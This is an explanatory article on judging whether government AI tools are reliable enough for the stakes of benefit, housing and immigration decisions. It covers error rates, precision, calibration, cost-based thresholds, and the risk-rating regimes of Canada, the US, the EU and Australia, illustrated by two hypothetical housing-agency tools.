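# Matching the reliability of AI outputs to the stakes of a government decision

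## What an AI recommendation does inside a government decision

Public agencies decide who receives a benefit, a permit, a visa or help with housing, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) in the process. These are administrative decisions, meaning decisions by a public body that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. An AI recommendation is any score, flag, summary or proposed outcome that a system gives to an official or a member of the public. In most cases a person still makes the final decision, but the recommendation can influence it, because an official may read a file differently after seeing that the system flagged it.

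Agencies have good reasons to want help from AI. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani et al., 2024) describes an American benefits system that was struggling without it. Unemployment offices paid 97% of claims on time before the pandemic and fewer than 60% once applications surged. In 2022, nearly half of food assistance denials were either wrongly decided by a human official or sent without proper notice. An imperfect tool may well do better than the office that adopts it. Whether it is reliable enough for a particular job depends on the stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong outcome does, to whom, for how long, and how easily the agency can undo it.

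### From a web link to a final decision

AI recommendations range from very light to very heavy influence on the outcome. At the light end, a system points a visitor to a web page. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced in May 2026 the launch of GOV.UK Chat in the British government's app. The tool answers questions from published guidance and links to the source. A system has slightly more influence when it suggests a service or option that seems to suit the person. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from the Canadian immigration department (IRCC), describes an experiment that recommends places where economic immigrants could settle, based on predicted income, regional statistics and the person's own preferences. Immigrants can ignore the recommendation.

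AI summaries written for officials can affect decisions more directly. In 2024 the British Home Office piloted a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool saved decision-makers 23 minutes per case. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration-law information service, criticises such tools for writing new text for the official to consider rather than only organising what the applicant said, as an index would. If the summary leaves out a fact, the official may never consider it.

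Governments also use AI to help choose whom to investigate. Since May 2022 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a model that scores requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and sends the risky ones to a caseworker. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is now testing another model, which picks existing claims for review, and that staff make every decision. A month earlier the department had told MPs that it uses no AI model to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a caseworker reviews a flagged claim before any investigation, but the flag has already affected the claimant by prompting that review. In the US, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI that looks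 for problems in food-assistance cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

A system can also recommend approval or refusal. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), states that the department's tools never refuse an application or recommend refusing one. Its tool for visitor records approves the eligibility of routine applications and passes all the others to an officer, who also makes the final decision and can overturn the tool. Ruling out automated refusals removes the most obvious danger, but some danger may remain. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports a study in which automated sorting affected outcomes long before an officer signed a refusal.

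At the far end, the system makes the decision without a person. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describes how Canada approves some electronic travel authorisations this way, using rules written by officers. The Canadian system could only approve applications. Michigan's fraud system was about as automated, but it falsely accused thousands of people on unemployment benefit, some of whom reported fines as high as $100,000.

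Opinions differ about exactly how to rank AI tools by their influence on a decision. Martin and colleagues rank a customer-service chatbot above a tool that summarises documents. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* roughly reverses that order. Its rules cover summaries that officers use to determine eligibility, but not a chatbot that directs people to government websites. A chatbot's influence depends largely on what it does. Offering a link has little influence, but if the chatbot wrongly tells a person she does not qualify, she may not apply, and then no official will see the mistake.

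### How the systems reach an output, and how they go wrong

A rules program applies instructions that people wrote in advance, such as rejecting any applicant under 18 or sending a file with a missing document to an officer. Given the same facts it always returns the same answer, and anyone with access to the rules can trace why. It typically goes wrong when a rule no longer matches the law, because it then applies that rule to everyone. In Australia, the law until 2022 required officials to reduce or cancel a job seeker's income support after persistent failures to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion and required them to consider the person's circumstances first. Nobody updated the computer system, so it went on cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found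 that 964 people lost their income support unlawfully as a result. Quality checks at both responsible agencies missed the error, presumably in part because the software was working as designed.

A model trained on past cases derives its own criteria from them. Developers give it thousands of old files with their recorded outcomes, and the model finds which features went with which outcome and then gives each new file a probability. The Canadian immigration department, for example, uses earlier applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. The department turns the patterns it finds into if-then rules, which staff review before use, so the distinction between a trained model and a rules program is not always clear. The estimate predicts what an officer would do, which is usually, but not always, what the law requires.

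A model that selects people for review typically errs by treating a person like the group they resemble. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the DWP's model for benefit advances sent too many claimants aged 45 and over, and too many non-UK nationals, for review. The same model was about three times better than a random sample at finding fraud risk. An agency that looked only at how well the model found fraud risk would miss that it selected too many people from these groups.

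A language model has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question and some source documents, it composes an answer piece by piece. It typically errs by producing fluent text that is incomplete or false. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that when GOV.UK Chat falls short, it has often answered only some parts of a question, and such partial answers read as smoothly as complete ones. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a similar point from Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, who said that much of the risk lies in how far people trust responses that merely sound plausible.

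All three kinds of system also depend on the facts they receive. A slight mismatch between the incomes an eligible person reports on two aid applications can push them out of a programme, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

### Counting the errors in 100 applications

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 applications a year for housing support, 70% of them from eligible people. It has two tools: Tool A suggests services to visitors to the agency's website, and Tool B reads each application and recommends that an official approve or refuse it. Here is how Tool B might perform on a typical 100 applications, if the agency had carefully established the right answer to each.

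| | Applicant is eligible | Applicant is not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool B recommends approval | 67 | 2 | 69 |
| Tool B recommends refusal | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Two cells contain mistakes. If officials follow the tool, the 2 become wrongful approvals, where the agency grants support to people who are not entitled to it, and the 3 become wrongful refusals, where it denies support to people who are.

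Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right, here 67 plus 28 out of 100, or 95%. People usually quote this figure, but on its own it can mislead badly. The British data protection regulator's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (ICO, 2023) gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of emails are spam. A filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but useless. Similarly, a tool that recommended approval for every housing application without examining any of them would be 70% accurate.

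Precision is the share of a system's flags that are correct. If the flag is "refuse", Tool B flags 31 cases, 28 of them correctly, so its precision is about 90%. Roughly one in ten of the people it would turn away is therefore entitled to support, which sounds much worse than 95% accuracy, although both figures come from the same table.

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the trait being looked for. Eligibility in the example has a base rate of 70%. Fraud is usually much rarer, and a lower base rate reduces precision. Suppose that 2% of the agency's 100,000 applications were fraudulent, and that a model correctly classified 95% of the fraudulent applications and 95% of the honest ones. It would flag 1,900 of the 2,000 fraudulent applications and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones, so 72% of the flagged applications would be honest.

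Real systems have produced proportions like this. The Guardian reported that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims a DWP system marked as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. It also reported that more than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation.

A system with low precision can still be useful, since finding one fraud in every three flagged claims may be far better than picking claims at random. Its precision has to be compared with the base rate, which can be difficult. In 2024-25 the DWP's targeted reviews found errors in 20% of the Universal Credit claims they checked, while a random sample found errors in 24%. That looks worse than chance, but the department objects, fairly, that the random exercise counts any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for larger ones, as the National Audit Office notes. The two percentages therefore cannot show whether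 the targeting works.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. Suppose Tool B gives each application a probability of eligibility, and 20 of the 100 score 90%. If about 18 of those 20 applicants are eligible, the scores are well calibrated at that level. If only 14 are, the scores are too high, and an official who reads "90%" as "nearly certain" will approve too many applications. Calibration matters most where an agency acts on the score itself, for instance by approving every application above a set threshold.

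### Why the same 95% can be ample or unacceptable

Suppose both tools are right 95% of the time. Five in every 100 visitors to the website see a suggestion from Tool A that does not suit them. They lose perhaps a minute looking elsewhere on the site. Nobody loses a right to anything, provided the other services remain easy to find and the tool never tells visitors they are ineligible. An accuracy of 95% is probably more than enough for this job.

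At 95% accuracy, Tool B makes 5,000 wrong recommendations a year. On the proportions in the table, 3,000 of these are recommendations to refuse people who qualify for housing support, some of whom could lose their homes before an appeal corrected the error. The accuracy figure does not determine how many of the errors are wrongful refusals. Tool B would still be 95% accurate if all 5,000 errors were wrongful approvals, which would cost the agency money, or if all were wrongful refusals, which would turn away 5,000 eligible applicants.

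Two of the British tools form a similar pair, with almost the same reported accuracy but different stakes. The Government Digital Service puts the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers at 90%. In the asylum pilot, specialists read every summary before use and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, which left 91%, though the two teams used different tests. The government released the chatbot to the public with a warning to check its answers. A 9% failure rate in asylum summaries is much harder to accept, because the decision may determine whether a person receives protection, and routine use might not include a specialist who reads every summary first.

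Whether Tool B is fit for use depends on more than its error count. Explainability is how far the agency can give the true reasons for an output in a form its audience can use. It matters because a refused applicant needs to know the reasons to contest them. Human validation means that a person checks an AI recommendation, and can change it, before it takes effect. This could catch some of the 3,000 errors, though officials tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). Training records, the past cases and outcomes from which a model learns, may themselves contain wrongful refusals. A model that copied those refusals would look accurate when tested against the same records.

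Most published government cases involve older technology. The asylum summariser used a GPT-4-based model, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. Language models in late 2026 are far stronger, so its 9% figure is a poor guide to how a current model would perform on the same transcripts. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its first benchmark to 90% in early 2026, partly because the underlying models improved.

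Even so, an agency that adopts a stronger model still doesn't know how often its own tool is right. Better AI would not have prevented the Australian cancellations, which happened because nobody had updated the software to match the statute. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tried GOV.UK Chat after its launch and found it helpful for signposting, but thought its accuracy might still be limited. The housing agency would have to run Tool B on its own applications, under its own eligibility rules, and fill in the four cells of the table.

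## Rating the stakes of the decision

The error table for Tool B shows how many eligible people it would turn away, but not how badly each of them would be hurt. Governments account for the severity of harm with a rating, usually made before a system goes live, that determines how much testing, explanation and human checking the system needs. The rating applies to a particular use of the software, so the same model can be rated low for helping a visitor find a web page and high for helping an official refuse an application.

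### Five questions about a wrong outcome

The rating starts with how a wrong output would affect the person. For Tool B, the worst realistic case is that the agency refuses an eligible family, which then loses its home. A wrongful approval mostly costs the agency money, though it can also hurt the applicant if the agency later demands repayment. It makes sense to rate the two errors separately, and to rate the worst realistic case, because evictions would barely show in an average over 100,000 applications.

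The next question is whether anyone can undo the harm, which is different from whether the agency can reverse the decision. An appeal may restore the payments and even the arrears, but it cannot return a flat that the landlord has since let to somebody else. Canada's official questionnaire rightly covers the reversibility of a decision's impacts, with options from "reversible" to "irreversible" (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025).

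How long the harm lasts depends partly on how quickly the agency handles appeals. If appeals take six months, a wrongful refusal lasts at least six months for people who appeal, and probably longer for those who don't. An agency with slow appeals should therefore give the same tool a higher stakes rating than an agency with fast ones.

The next factor is the number of people affected. The Canadian questionnaire records the proportion of clients a system will be applied to, which for Tool B is 100%. An office with only 200 applications a year would give the same answer, so the absolute number is worth recording too. On the earlier figures, Tool B would recommend refusing 3,000 eligible applicants a year. But the number of people affected should not override the severity of the harm. If Tool A had a million visitors a year and wasted a minute for 5% of them, they would lose more than 800 hours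 in total. That loss matters, but few people would consider it comparable to even one eviction.

The last question is how much the output affects the outcome, which is very little for Tool A and possibly a great deal for Tool B. I would ask it last because someone who starts with it may decide that the stakes are low, since an official makes the decision, and skip the other questions. An eviction is just as serious when a person has checked the output, although the check can make it less likely.

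Canada's rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision, and the American rules allow a high rating with or without human oversight.

### Canada's points system

Canada has turned questions like these into a score. Federal departments that use a system to make or support administrative decisions must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. They rate each system with the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Each answer is worth a fixed number of points. In *aia eia js*, a public copy of the questionnaire's code, an example question gives 3 points for "yes" and none for "no". Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final results.

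The total, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels. The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table combines the current score bands with the duties in a draft of those amendments, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

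| Level | Score | Likely impacts | Outside experts to consult | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief, easily reversible | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, possibly ongoing | At least one | Deputy head of the department |
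| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | At least two | Treasury Board |

The biggest step is between Levels II and III. Under the draft, a Level II system can decide cases without direct human involvement, but at Level III a person must make the final decision.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation: whom the department consulted, how it checks its data, whether it keeps an audit trail, and how people can challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 62 of these points (80%) may deduct 15% from its risk score.

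### Scoring the two housing tools

Tool A would not need a score in Canada, since the Government of Canada's scope guide excludes chatbots like it. Tool B closely matches one of the guide's examples of a covered system, one that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The guide encourages departments to consider complying voluntarily where the directive does not apply, so the housing agency might score both tools.

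The scores below are illustrative, based on rough judgments of where each tool would fall within each area. The agency would have to complete the official form to get official scores.

| Area | Maximum | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 5 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 5 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Impact | 52 | 10 | 38 |
| Data | 55 | 10 | 33 |
| **Total** | **169** | **34 (20%)** | **104 (62%)** |

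Tool A is rated Level I and Tool B Level III. Most of Tool B's points come from two areas, impact and data. It scores points for impact because it makes assessments that require judgment, it covers every applicant, and a wrong refusal can damage a person's health and finances for years. It scores points for data because it uses personal information from several sources, including unstructured documents such as letters and leases. It gets only one point under "decision". That area has a single question with eight boxes, apparently worth a point each, and housing benefits fall under one of them, social assistance.

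Suppose the agency earns 64 of the 77 mitigation points, or 83%. The deduction takes Tool B from 104 points to about 88 out of 169, or 52%, which is barely Level III. If it had started with 99 points, the deduction would have taken it to 84, just under 50%, which is Level II. Whether a person has to make the final decision on each application would then depend on a difference of five points. Consultations and audit trails are worth having, but it seems odd that they can lower a rating of impact when they do not make losing a home any less harmful.

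Another strange effect of the weights is that harmless answers about software and data can offset a severe harm to a person. Data is worth slightly more than impact, 55 points against 52. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and zero on everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%. That would put it at Level II even if its errors were irreversible, though no real system would score zero on everything else.

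### American, European and Australian thresholds

The United States uses a single threshold instead of a scale. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume are high-impact when the output has that role. One covers applications for critical federal services and benefits, including access to public housing, so an American version of Tool B would be presumed high-impact.

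Seven minimum practices follow from that label:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system
- continued monitoring
- training for the staff who operate it
- human oversight
- a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices or stop using the system. The requirements do not apply to a use in a presumed category if an official determines in writing that it does not meet the definition. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and can certify a small, short pilot as exempt. Agencies must publish a summary of each determination and waiver, with the reasons.

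Much depends on the words "principal basis", which the memorandum does not define further. An official who reads Tool B's recommendation alongside the application could argue that the application was the principal basis. But the memorandum says "a" principal basis, and a decision can have more than one, so the recommendation could also count. The memorandum says elsewhere that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, but that passage does not extend the definition.

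American and Canadian rules also differ over simple software. The memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Canada includes them if they replace or assist judgment, but leaves out those that apply a straightforward legal criterion such as a minimum age. The Australian software that kept cancelling income support after Parliament gave officials discretion would fall outside the American definition. The Canadian rules would arguably have covered it once the law changed, because it was then replacing a judgment that the law required a person to make.

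The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes an annex of high-risk uses, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Tool B is clearly such a system. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment that a person will make. A tool that sorted an applicant's documents by date might qualify. Tool B would not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation.

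After an amendment in 2026, the duties for listed high-risk uses apply from December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance. A European housing agency that installed Tool B today could run it for more than three years before those duties applied, provided it did not significantly change the design. Data protection law would still apply during that time.

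In Australia's federal government, officials start with a short threshold assessment, in which they rate the likelihood and consequences of several kinds of harm. They can stop there if every risk is low, but go on to a full assessment if any is medium or high. Tool A would probably need only the threshold assessment, while Tool B would need the full one.

All four approaches give much the same result for these two tools. The results are more likely to differ for tools in between, such as one that summarises an application for an official. Canada explicitly covers that summary. In the US, the result depends on whether the summary is a principal basis for the decision, and in Europe on whether it counts as preparation.

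### When a recommendation is already a decision

Whether Canada's rules cover a chatbot depends partly on who uses it. They cover one that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that gives links to the public. Departments seem to read this scope broadly. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026) concerns a tool that searches pay policies for advisers and summarises them with links. Tool A does something similar for the public, but the advisers go on to resolve people's pay cases.

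European law puts more weight on how an output is used. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by the agency is itself an automated decision if the lender using it draws strongly on it. Plainstamp's compliance guide, *EU GDPR Article 22*, explains that under this ruling, passing the score to a human lender makes no difference when the score drives the outcome.

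The case concerned private lending, but the reasoning also applies to Tool B. If officials almost always follow its recommendations, the law may treat the agency's decisions as automated, regardless of its official procedures. Adding a nominal reviewer would not help. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation paper, quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rule "by fabricating human involvement". DLA Piper, a law firm, also warns that high volumes can quietly turn a decision-support tool into one that effectively decides. The housing agency should take this risk seriously because it handles 100,000 applications a year.

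Officials should agree with Tool B whenever it is right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that they are deferring to it. But the tool is wrong in about 5% of cases, so if officials changed only 0.5% of its recommendations, they would be letting through at least nine in ten of its errors.

Recommending a service can also have high stakes. Austria's public employment service developed a model that estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into high, medium and low groups. The agency planned to concentrate its expensive training on the middle group because it expected the top group to find jobs anyway and the bottom group to benefit too little. Officially, the model only helped caseworkers choose suitable support, and they could change a person's group, but a jobseeker in the bottom group could still lose access to training. Austria's data protection authority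 prohibited the system in 2020, before its planned national launch, and the dispute then went through the courts.

Poland did use a similar system. Its employment offices categorised jobseekers with a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The EU's data protection supervisor uses the case as an example of how staff may have the formal power to override a system but lack the independence or confidence to do so.

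Unlike Tool A, these systems allocate something scarce. Tool A can suggest any number of web pages to any number of visitors, and nobody loses a place because somebody else saw a link. Suppose the agency had a rent-deposit fund that could help only 500 households a year, and most applicants heard of it through Tool A. Tool A's suggestions would then largely determine who got the money, and the agency should rate the stakes accordingly.

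### How ratings go wrong

The people who rate a system often want to use it, and a high rating means more work for them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives some indication of the effect. Its reporters contacted 28 agencies after the American deadline of April 3. The Environmental Protection Agency had changed a records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy had done the same with both of its deployed high-impact uses, so the seven practices no longer applied to them. The Department of Veterans Affairs had moved four uses back to an earlier stage or retired them. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an updated inventory.

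Some of this may be proper. The two Energy uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, which is probably not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. Under the memorandum, agencies are supposed to retire tools that do not meet its requirements. The summaries that agencies must publish should let readers check whether a use changed or only its label. The missing inventories are harder to defend, because agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop.

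Agencies also seem to read the definition very differently. Veterans Affairs listed 90 deployed high-impact uses, many presumably medical. The Department of Labor listed one, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and the Small Business Administration listed none.

A department can underrate the stakes of its own project even when it completes a detailed questionnaire. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for backlog reduction* is a published assessment of an assistant that advises staff on public servants' unresolved pay cases, starting with those more than a year old. The department stated that its clients were particularly vulnerable, but rated the effect of the decisions on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". It rated the effect on well-being as moderate, citing the greater job satisfaction of staff who would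 use the tool. In both answers, the department seems to have considered the benefits of an assistant that works, but not the harm to an employee whose pay it gets wrong.

The assistant scored 54 points, or 46 after the 15% deduction, which placed it in Level II. The score came from an older *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* with 51 risk questions and a maximum of 126 points. A harsher answer on economic interests would have added only two or three points and left the level unchanged. Because each answer counts for so little, a mistaken answer has little effect on the result, but so does a very serious harm.

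Missing knowledge also lowers the score. Under the current instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question chooses the option with the fewest points. A department that has never checked whether Tool B's training records are biased could therefore get a lower score than one that checked and found a problem. Completing the form again before launch should fill some of these gaps, but assigning the most points to unknown answers would give departments a reason to find out.

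Scores from different years are also hard to compare. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for two employment insurance tools, one tool has 30 points and is rated Level I, but the other has 27 points and is rated Level II, probably because the department used different versions of the form. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) describes how officials have repeatedly revised the questions and the scoring.

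### Categories or scores

Simple categories are quick to apply and hard to argue with. An official or an applicant's lawyer can see in a minute that Tool B helps decide who gets housing support, and no number of reassuring answers about software can offset that fact. The drawback is that all seven American practices apply to a use just above the line and none apply to a use just below it, which gives people a reason to dispute the label. A list can also miss uses that its writers did not foresee, and the American one is explicitly not exhaustive.

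Graded scores let requirements increase with the potential harm, so a search tool for pay advisers needs less scrutiny than a system that recommends refusing asylum. But the scores are less precise than they look. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others, and reasonable people could have chosen different weights. The written answers may be the most valuable part of the Canadian system. Anyone can read the pay assistant's assessment and see that the reasoning about economic interests is weak, which they couldn't do if the department had published only "Level II".

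The two approaches work better together. A category can set a minimum rating, so that any system that can contribute to refusing someone housing support counts as high-stakes, whatever its total score. The detailed questions can then show which harms need the most attention and whether a use should be rated above that minimum. Tool B would then stay at Level III or higher even if better paperwork lowered its score below 50%.

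Tool A can keep its low rating as long as it only suggests services. If the agency later let it tell visitors whether they qualify for support, the stakes would be close to those of Tool B. In one respect they would be worse, because a visitor wrongly told they don't qualify may never apply, and would then have no decision to appeal.

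## Turning the stakes into a required accuracy

A Level III rating means that Tool B needs close scrutiny, but it does not settle whether 95% accuracy is enough. Official rules seldom give a number. Canada's directive and the American memorandum both require testing without setting a pass mark, and the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to a body that advises American agencies on procedure, lists the lack of clear performance standards among the problems with current practice. The housing agency therefore has to work out its own figure, and it can start by estimating how much harm each kind of error does.

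### The costs of the two errors

Suppose the agency estimates that a wrongful approval costs 1,000 dollars, since it later recovers some of the money, and that a wrongful refusal costs an average of 9,000 dollars. For example, nine in ten wrongly refused households might lose 1,000 dollars each through late payments, while the tenth loses its home at a cost of 81,000 dollars.

Now take an applicant whose probability of being eligible is p. If the agency approves, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × 1,000. If it refuses, the expected cost is p × 9,000. Approval is the cheaper choice when p is above the decision threshold:

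**cost of wrongful approval ÷ (cost of wrongful approval + cost of wrongful refusal)**

For Tool B, that is 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.10. If the agency had to decide on the spot, it should approve even an applicant with a 15% chance of being eligible, because approving 100 such applicants would cost 85,000 in wrongful approvals, while refusing them all would cost 135,000 in wrongful refusals.

For Tool A, suppose a useless suggestion does a visitor 2 units of harm and a missed service does 40. The threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 40), or about 0.05, so the website should show any service with at least a one in 20 chance of suiting the visitor. Many suggestions will then be useless, which is fine as long as the list stays short enough to read.

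A developer who only wanted the highest accuracy would set the threshold at 0.50, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Suppose Tool B made its 2 wrongful approvals and 3 wrongful refusals per 100 applications at that setting, and that lowering the threshold to 0.10 would move ten more applications from refusal to approval, two of them from eligible people. Accuracy would fall from 95% to 89%, but the lower threshold would still be better because it would reduce the cost of the errors from 29,000 to 19,000 per 100 applications.

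### Adding a human check

The two thresholds are close, even though much more is at stake with Tool B, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the two costs. The size of the costs starts to matter when the agency has a third option, paying an official to check the case.

Suppose a check costs 50 and always gives the right answer, although real reviewers make mistakes. Checking one of Tool A's suggestions would never be worth the cost, because even a missed service costs only 40. For Tool B, approving without a check is cheaper when (1 − p) × 1,000 is less than 50, which means p is above 0.95. Refusing without a check is cheaper only when p × 9,000 is less than 50, which means p is below about 0.006. An official should check every case in between.

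Under these cutoffs, Tool B must be right at least 95% of the time to approve applications on its own, and about 99.4% of the time to refuse them. In the earlier error table, 67 of its 69 recommended approvals were right (97%), but only 28 of its 31 recommended refusals were (90%). On average, then, the tool is accurate enough to approve applications on its own but far from accurate enough to refuse them.

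The table applies these costs to a full year of 100,000 applications.

| Policy | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Human checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 million |
| Follow Tool B every time | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 29.0 million |
| Check every application | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 5.0 million |
| Follow Tool B's approvals and check its refusals | 2,000 | 0 | 31,000 | 3.55 million |

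At these prices, following a tool that is 95% accurate is barely better than approving everyone without reading the applications, though in practice approving everyone would soon attract more ineligible applicants. The cheapest of these policies is to accept the tool's approvals and check its refusals. The agency could probably save a little more by also checking approvals that score below 0.95.

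Annual counts also make errors easier to picture than percentages do. If one in ten of the 3,000 wrongly refused households loses its home, that is 300 homes a year, and an official who would approve a 3% error rate might hesitate to accept that many.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

These cutoffs are correct only if p is the applicant's real chance of being eligible. Suppose Tool B gives a group of applicants a score of 96%, but only 80% of them are eligible. The agency would approve them automatically at an expected cost of 200 each, four times the cost of a check.

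Scoring errors are worse at the bottom of the scale. If applicants with a score of 0.5% really have a 3% chance of being eligible, each automatic refusal has an expected cost of 270 instead of 45. Such low scores are also hard to verify. The agency would have to check about 540 of these applications and find no eligible applicants to be reasonably confident that the true eligibility rate was below the cutoff.

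A model can rank cases well and still give badly calibrated scores, sometimes because of how its developers trained it. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that covers people injured in accidents, uses a model to approve claims. Only about 4% of past claims had been declined, so the developers raised that share to 15% in the training data to stop the model from ignoring declines (ACC, 2018). This is a standard technique, but it makes declines look more common than they are. Unless someone corrects the scores afterwards, a claim with a score of 80% would have about a 94% chance of acceptance. An agency can address this by checking the actual outcomes of claims at each score, as ACC also did.

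### When the agency is looking for something rare

When fraud is rare, most of a model's fraud flags can be wrong, as the earlier example showed. A slightly weaker model might catch 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. If 2% of 100,000 claims were fraudulent, it would flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones, so only about 27% of its flags would be right.

About 82% of the same model's flags would be right where the fraud rate was 20%, but only about 8% where it was 0.5%. A supplier's test results from another agency can therefore be accurate and still give the wrong impression of how the model will perform.

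Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the agency does next. Suppose that paying a fraudulent claim costs 1,000 and stopping an honest household's support costs 9,000. If the agency's only options were to pay or to stop the support, it should stop only when the probability of fraud was above 90%. A flag that is right 27% of the time falls far short of that. But a check that costs 50 is worthwhile once the probability of fraud passes 5%, so the same flag easily justifies having an official check the claim.

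To reach 90% precision while still catching 1,800 fraudulent claims, the model could wrongly flag only 200 honest claims instead of 4,900. It would have to clear 99.8% of honest claims, up from 95%. When fraud is this rare, a model that sounds very accurate can be good enough for choosing whom to check but far too inaccurate for deciding whom to cut off.

### Automating approvals in New Zealand and Canada

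Some agencies already let software approve cases but leave every refusal to a person. ACC handles more than two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Since September 2018, its system has automatically accepted claims that score above a cutoff and sent the rest to staff, but it cannot decline a claim. According to ACC's *claims approval privacy impact assessment*, ACC aimed for results similar to those of its staff. It doesn't seem to have derived the cutoff from the costs of errors.

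Before the launch, ACC tested possible cutoffs on claims from late 2016. The table gives some of the results, with the last column calculated from ACC's counts.

| Share of diagnoses accepted automatically | Score cutoff | Later declined | Accuracy | Later declined in the last tenth added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.71% | 60 of 64,199 | 99.91% | 0.14% |
| 70% | 99.43% | 132 of 89,879 | 99.85% | 0.35% |
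| 80% | 99.09% | 218 of 102,718 | 99.79% | 0.67% |
| 90% | 97.73% | 409 of 115,558 | 99.65% | 1.49% |

The last column matters most for choosing a cutoff. Going from 80% to 90% barely changes the overall accuracy, but the cases it adds are much riskier than the average case. Accepting them without a check makes sense only if a wrongful approval costs less than about 67 times as much as a check. In the housing example, a wrongful approval costs 20 times as much, so these cases could be accepted without one. ACC adds that most of the later declines were due to information that arrived after the claim was registered, so the model's own error rate was lower.

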